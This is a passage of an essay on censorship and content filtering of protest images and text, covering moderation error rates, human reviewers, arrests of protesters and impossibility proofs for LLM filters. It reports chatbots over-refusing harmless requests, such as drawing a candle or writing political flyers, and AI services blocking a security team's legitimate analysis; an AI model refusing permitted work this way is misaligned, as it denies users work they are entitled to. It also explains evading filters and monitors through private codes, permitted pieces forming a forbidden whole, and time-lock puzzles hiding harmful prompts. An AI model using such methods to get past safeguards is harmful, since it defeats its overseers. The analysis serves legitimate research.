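ASPI also has a point of view. It is a think tank founded to give the Australian government ideas on defence and security, and it describes itself as independent and non-partisan. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study, and the study is openly critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The response rates are less open to interpretation than the explanations, and ASPI has published the image sources and the models' answers so others can check them.

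American models also refuse political requests unevenly. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law, although the request came from an Australian internet address.

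Some models cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both. The models were asked for text, so the results are not directly comparable with ASPI's.

A harmless request can also become sensitive on a particular date. HRIC (2025), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China, reports that on 4 June 2025 the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek would not draw a candle or give the date. Refusing to draw a candle would also block people who want the picture for a birthday.

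### Blocking too much and too little

Commercial services can block innocent posts and miss forbidden ones at the same time, so a wide filter that blocks more innocent posts does not necessarily miss fewer forbidden ones.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services that check text for hate speech. The table shows results for two of their four collections. HateXplain contains short posts, many with openly hateful language. SBIC concentrates on stereotypes and other hate expressed indirectly.

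| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts blocked | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts blocked | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective (owned by Google) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

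OpenAI's service blocked too many harmless posts in the first collection and missed over half of the hateful ones in the second. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. Hateful posts often name their targets, but so do posts by people talking about their own lives or objecting to abuse. In one test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of those it flagged were harmless. An insult that names no group and uses no slur contains little that the filter can detect. A picture filter that treats crowds as a sign of protest would have the same weakness.

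The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the services have probably changed since. About half the posts in each collection were hateful, whereas nearly all posts on a real platform are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 posts out of 100,000 are hateful and a filter has the error rates that OpenAI's service had on SBIC. It would catch 466 hateful posts and block 8,910 harmless ones, so only 5% of its flags would be correct. Real results should be better, because most everyday posts are easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in a hate-speech collection.

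A mistake can spread if many platforms rent the same model. ECNL (2025), a European legal organisation, says companies have disproportionately labelled content about Palestine as terrorist, and warns that such a bias affects every platform using the model unless each one corrects it. If one platform wrongly removes a user's post, the others could then remove it too.

Bluesky's narrower filter missed most unsafe posts in the test by Majumdar and colleagues, and a second study had a similar result. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. But in 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had labelled.

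### The people who check the flags

Human reviewers can make a wide filter usable by sorting its flags. In the invented example, the detector flagged 100,094 photographs a day. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, one day's flags take 278 hours to review, or about 35 eight-hour shifts.

Checking every flag is affordable where wages are low. ASPI reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements from 2025 and found that content reviewers most often earn between ¥3,000 and ¥6,000 a month (about US$420 to US$840). At the higher figure, with 22 shifts a month, checking would cost roughly US$1,300 a day in wages. A flag can therefore be worth having even if it is right only once in 1,050 times. But each reviewer would look at almost 2,900 photographs in a shift and find fewer than three protests, and a bored reviewer may well miss one.

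Some employers want reviewers who know Uyghur or Tibetan, as well as having the political judgement that the software lacks. The job advertisements also ask reviewers to report wrongly blocked posts, missed ones and new slang. In Baidu's moderation product, for example, software sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues, people judge satire and coded language, and their decisions become training data for the next version. ASPI expects companies to need these workers less as the technology improves.

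Job advertisements are good evidence that companies still want human judgement, but they don't show how accurate the reviewers are or how many posts they check.

Careful judgement also takes time. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky took a median of 7.1 seconds to label a post as pornography and 8.4 days to label one as rude. They interpret the delay as a sign of human involvement. After eight days, most of a protest photograph's viewers would already have seen it.

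By June 2026, Meta had replaced people with language models for about half of its review requests, Wallace reports. Meta says that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a system that is better on average can still be worse on satire or a new political symbol, which make up a small share of posts.

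Prominent users may have a person review their case sooner. When the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his posts, Meta gave an electoral court a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

### Punishing people instead of blocking pictures

A state can also punish the people who protest or share the pictures. Richardson, in an article that the advocacy group Chinese Human Rights Defenders republished, describes three people who took part in the protests of November 2022:

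- Chen Pinlin filmed the protests on his phone. He spent more than two years in detention before receiving a sentence of over three years for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".
- Yashar Shohret performed an elegy and later received a three-year sentence for "advocating extremism".
- Zeng Yuxuan held up a blank sheet, later faced a charge of sedition, and then became a victim of enforced disappearance, in which a state secretly detains someone.

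The total number of arrests is still unknown, Richardson writes, and so is the fate of many of the people arrested.

Punishing people for holding up blank paper avoids some of the problems of filtering photographs of it. A filter has to classify every photograph, usually within seconds and with little information about the person who posted it. Police can choose a few people and spend weeks finding out what they meant. The charges are also vague enough that a prosecutor may not need to quote any forbidden words, so a person holding a blank sheet can still be prosecuted even if a text search misses the photograph.

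The police don't have to find everyone, either. Someone who has heard about Chen's sentence may decide not to film the next protest, which leaves no video for a filter to block. Account suspensions work in a similar way with less effort, since other users learn to avoid an ambiguous phrase when someone loses a WeChat account for posting it.

The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the pictures that people decided not to post. Richardson reports that many protesters outside China wore masks because they feared punishment when they returned, or harm to their families. But fear did not stop everyone. In August 2025, after leaving the country, Qi Hong had slogans against the Communist Party projected onto a building in Chengdu, and the police questioned his mother.

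Police looking for silent symbols can also make mistakes when they react to the scene. On 4 June 2025, Hong Kong police took away several people they suspected of marking the Tiananmen anniversary, sources told Radio Free Asia. They included an elderly woman and two schoolgirls with white flowers, and a man sitting silently in a park with an electronic candle. The place and date made their meaning fairly easy to guess, but anyone carrying white flowers there for another reason would have looked the same. A mistaken arrest can harm someone far more than a mistakenly blocked photograph, which can be restored the next day.

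## Whether a complete filter is possible

Better software would avoid some of the mistakes that filters make now, but could any software catch every forbidden message and block nothing else? Two groups of computer scientists have proved that certain filters on what people ask language models, and on what the models answer, can't exist. How far these proofs apply to a photograph of a blank sheet depends on their premises.

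### Rules about form and rules about meaning

"Block any post containing one of these 500 phrases" is a rule about form. "Block any post that calls for the president's removal" is a rule about meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these syntactic and semantic censorship, using "censorship" for any filtering by a model's provider. In their definition, *P* is the set of permitted texts and a filter *f* works as follows:

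*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*, and otherwise *x*′,

where *x*′ is a permitted substitute such as a refusal.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a simple program can filter any list of banned phrases without error, reading the text once, character by character. The rule can include a little context, such as banning a word unless a certain other word comes straight after it. When a keyword search for "ass" blocks "association", the program has applied its rule correctly, but the rule poorly expressed what its author wanted.

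If a rule forbids a text because of its meaning, the text is still forbidden after someone rewords or translates it. A program therefore can't enforce the rule by looking for particular characters, and has to work out what the text means.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Glukhov and colleagues first argue that whether a text has a particular meaning can be undecidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly for every input in a finite time. Whether a text contains a given phrase is decidable, but whether a computer program will ever stop running, known as the halting problem, is undecidable. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

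Suppose a program *H* could always determine whether any other program stops. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops" and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such *H* can exist.

No filter can always tell whether a program will ever display a forbidden slogan. Any program can be modified to suppress its usual output and display the slogan once everything else has finished. The modified program displays the slogan only if the original stops, so such a filter could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any question about a program's results whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions a program takes while it runs.

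Glukhov and colleagues' argument then has four steps:

1. Language models can receive and write computer programs.
2. The rule forbids some programs because of what they do.
3. By Rice's theorem, no filter can decide this correctly for every program.
4. So no filter can enforce the rule correctly for every text.

The argument is valid, but its scope is much narrower than online speech. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real messages and computers, because messages have a limited length and computers have limited memory. They reply that checking programs is also hard in practice, as antivirus companies have found.

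The second step is a bigger problem for applying the argument to posts, because a slogan or a photograph is not a program that its audience runs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) nevertheless conclude in *Position* that deciding whether to censor text for its meaning is undecidable, a broader claim than their proof supports. Amer and colleagues extend the result to a recipient who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this is "not a theorem about persuasion".

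Undecidability does not rule out a complete filter for pictures of a fixed size, which shows how far the result is from ordinary moderation. A photograph with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel can take 2^24,000,000 forms. Because that number is finite, a complete table of answers would be a perfect filter once somebody had decided which pictures were forbidden, though the table would be too large to build. It would also need separate entries for each date, place and account if the same picture could be forbidden in one post and permitted in another.

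### Codes that the operator does not know

Another of Glukhov and colleagues' arguments does apply to messages of limited length. It has three premises:

1. A forbidden message is still forbidden in code if its recipient can decode it.
2. The model can put its answer into any code that the user describes.
3. The filter receives only the coded answer, and its operator does not know which codes the recipient can read.

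There is a proof that a filter must permit everything or nothing if it has to block forbidden meanings whatever code people have agreed on. Suppose only two messages exist, "Meet at the square", which is forbidden, and "Buy milk", which is permitted. Two friends may have agreed to swap the meanings, so "Buy milk" could tell one of them to go to the square. The filter therefore has to block both messages. The proof also works with more messages, because for any permitted message, some code swaps it with a forbidden one.

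The proof treats a message as forbidden if it *could* be coded, but very few notes about milk, for example, actually are. An operator who accepted an occasional miss could let all of those notes through and almost always be right. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but doesn't show how often a filter would fail.

Glukhov and colleagues also limit the result to filters that check only the model's answers. A filter that also checked the user's request might find a description of the code there. Messages between two people are harder to filter in this respect than a conversation with a chatbot, because the two people can agree on a code in person, and the platform that later carries their messages never receives that conversation.

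### Permitted pieces that form a forbidden whole

A filter that checks the form of messages rather than their meaning can still be evaded. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the meaning of a long message depends on its parts and how they fit together. A useful filter has to permit most of the parts, since harmless messages use them too. If it checks each message separately, a recipient who knows the arrangement can assemble a forbidden message from permitted ones. In principle, only a filter that permitted a single message would prevent this, because two different messages can stand for the 0s and 1s in which computers already store all text.

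The argument assumes that the recipient knows how to put the pieces together. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, a chatbot that supplies the letters of the alphabet teaches its user nothing, so the danger depends on how much the pieces reveal. Two people communicating have an easier task, because the sender already has the whole message and only needs to convey it.

The white squares that filled WeChat feeds in November 2022 were recognisable as a protest because dozens appeared in one evening. A single white profile picture could have been a matter of taste, and a filter that checked each picture separately had no information about the others.

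An operator can look for misuse spread over several accounts by checking many accounts together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI services that groups similar activity from different accounts and adds up weak signs of misuse. It sends only the more suspicious cases to a language model for a closer check. In simulated traffic, it caught such misuse about 30% earlier than a monitor that scored each conversation separately, though this advantage shrank as the amount of innocent traffic grew. It added almost no delay for about 99% of the traffic.

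*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor can only combine evidence from activity that it can link. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that proper defences against attacks built from individually permitted pieces will always make a model less useful to innocent users. A platform that treated a sudden wave of similar pictures as suspicious would also affect innocent users, because harmless crazes spread in waves too.

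### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider whether a fast filter can protect a slower, more powerful model. Operators prefer fast filters because each check costs money and delays the answer. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the filter must decide quickly after a shallow analysis while the model can reason at length.

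The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers proposed in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". They are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who has only *n* and *r* apparently has to square the number *t* times in a row. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The maker knows *p* and *q*, and can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

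For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77 and the exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The maker divides 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Anyone who doesn't know the two primes has to square ten times to reach 16. With numbers this small, anyone can find the primes and take the shortcut, but real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

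Ball and colleagues assume the following:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure. Nobody has proved this, but decades of experience support it.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that there are a great many of them.
- The filter is much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes *t* steps to solve, the filter has fewer than about *t*^ε steps, for some ε below 1.
- The filter has to let innocent prompts through.

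They prove that any model within the time limit then has a modified version that such a filter can't protect. The modified model treats nearly all innocent prompts as the original did, but certain prompts make it give harmful answers. In effect, these prompts hide the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. No filter within its time limit can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones with more than a slight advantage over guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the puzzles get larger.

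The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues describe the behaviour of their constructed model as "contrived and deliberately pathological", but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

One contrived model is enough to show that a filter alone can't guarantee safety, because a regulator who can't inspect a company's model can't be sure that it isn't a bad one. But one such model doesn't show that every filter fails on every model, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

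Ball and colleagues also prove a version in which the sender and the model share a secret key. Filters then fail even if they run for much longer than the model, unless they have enough time to break the encryption. This version needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Filters that check a model's answers can fail even when they have more computing time than the model, but only when the harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They note that such a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

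Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that companies must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorem supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that much weaker filters fail on some models, but not that an equally powerful filter would succeed.

### Private codes and public signs

In these proofs, the recipient has something the filter lacks, such as the key to a code or enough time to solve a puzzle. Two people with a private code fit this description well. If they have agreed that a photograph of a teapot means "the police came", even a perfect model could not work out that meaning from the photograph.

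Strangers have to understand a protester's sign from things they already know, and a censor can know those things too. The sign therefore can't depend on a secret code, so Glukhov and colleagues' third premise fails. Ball and colleagues' result doesn't apply either, because people understand a blank sheet within seconds, which doesn't take a calculation too long for the censor's computers. So neither proof rules out a censor learning what the blank sheet means and building a filter that recognises it.

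Many coded signs fall between these cases. Suppose that everyone who knows a code has a 0.1% chance of revealing it to the censor, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret among *N* people is then 0.999^*N*, which is 99.8% for two people, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.005% for 10,000. The 0.1% is invented, but a code that reaches a large audience is unlikely to stay secret for long.

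Censors still need time to learn a new public sign. In November 2022 they took a few days, and keyword lists lag behind new signs in the same way. How much the delay helps the sender depends on the message. A call to gather this evening has to stay up for only a few hours, whereas people who mark an anniversary every year need a sign that lasts or a new one each time.

After the censor learns what the sign means, the sign's innocent uses still give the sender some protection. As in the argument from empty text, if a protest post and an innocent post give the filter identical input, it will misclassify one of them. This rules out a perfect filter without relying on undecidability or cryptography.

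The censor can still catch every protest post by blocking all uses of the sign. Let *p* be the share of uses that are forbidden, *m* the cost to the censor of missing one, and *b* the cost of blocking an innocent one. Blocking everything is cheaper than blocking nothing when

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or *p* > *b* / (*b* + *m*).

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally harmful, blocking the sign does less harm than allowing it when more than half of its uses are forbidden. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a wrongful block, that threshold falls to one use in 51, or about 2%.

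A common object therefore protects a protester better than a rare one, but strangers need more clues to recognise it as a message. A photograph of a glass of water looks ordinary unless a caption, a date or a crowd suggests otherwise, and a filter can use those clues too.

### A filter can be useful without being complete

Both groups' proofs concern the worst case, so they show that some messages would defeat a filter but not that ordinary ones would. Amer and colleagues prove that the average error can be made arbitrarily small even when the rule is undecidable. Nearly all the messages that people send come from some finite collection, however large. A filter could pass the permitted messages in that collection and block everything else. It would never miss a forbidden message, and a large enough collection would make the share of permitted messages it blocked as small as anyone liked.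 The proof shows only that such a filter exists. To build it, somebody would have to judge every message in the collection.

A filter's low average error may not last if people change their messages to get past it. Suppose a share α of all posts are attempts to evade the filter, each attempt succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per post is at least ασλ, however well the filter handles all other posts. If one post in 10,000 is such an attempt, half of the attempts succeed and each success causes a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is at least 0.05 units per post.

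Whether an operator can accept this depends mostly on λ. If an AI company wants to keep instructions for a dangerous weapon secret, a single answer that reveals them could be a complete failure. A censor who wants to keep a protest small loses little if 20 people see a photograph that would otherwise have reached a million. The impossibility results therefore matter more to the company than to the censor.

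Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning should state which errors are acceptable, how often, and who reviews them. China's ban on inciting subversion is a rule about meaning, so a platform can't expect to enforce it without error.

### Limiting reach instead of judging content

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is better treated as a computer security problem, where engineers often have to manage risks they can't eliminate. One of their proposals is access control, which depends on who is asking and what that person or program may do. Each user, tool and file gets a level of trust, and a tool carries out instructions only from sources at its own level or above. An untrusted email then couldn't make an AI assistant send money, whatever the email said.

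They also describe an assistant that can choose only from answers people have approved in advance. People can check every answer on such a list, but the list would also leave out many harmless answers.

Rules about actions can be much easier to enforce than rules about meaning. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it can observe every action and stop it in time. A platform could limit how many groups may receive a forwarded picture, or make new accounts wait a week before posting, and a program could apply both rules without interpreting any pictures.

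Weibo's restrictions on overseas users around the Tiananmen anniversary did not depend on recognising what a post contained. A limit on forwarding works the same way. It can slow the spread of a new symbol before anyone at the platform understands it, which reduces the sender's head start, but it also slows harmless posts.

Access rules can also let through material that a content filter would block. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that a security team investigating a break-in and the person responsible for it may submit the same malicious code to an AI service. A filter that receives only the code cannot distinguish between them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial AI services had blocked its analysis of material from a real incident, so its staff used an openly available model on their own computers.

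A platform has the same difficulty with a journalist who quotes hate speech. It could verify journalists' identities and let their posts through, but under a censoring government, identity records could help the police find whoever first posted a picture of a blank sheet of paper.
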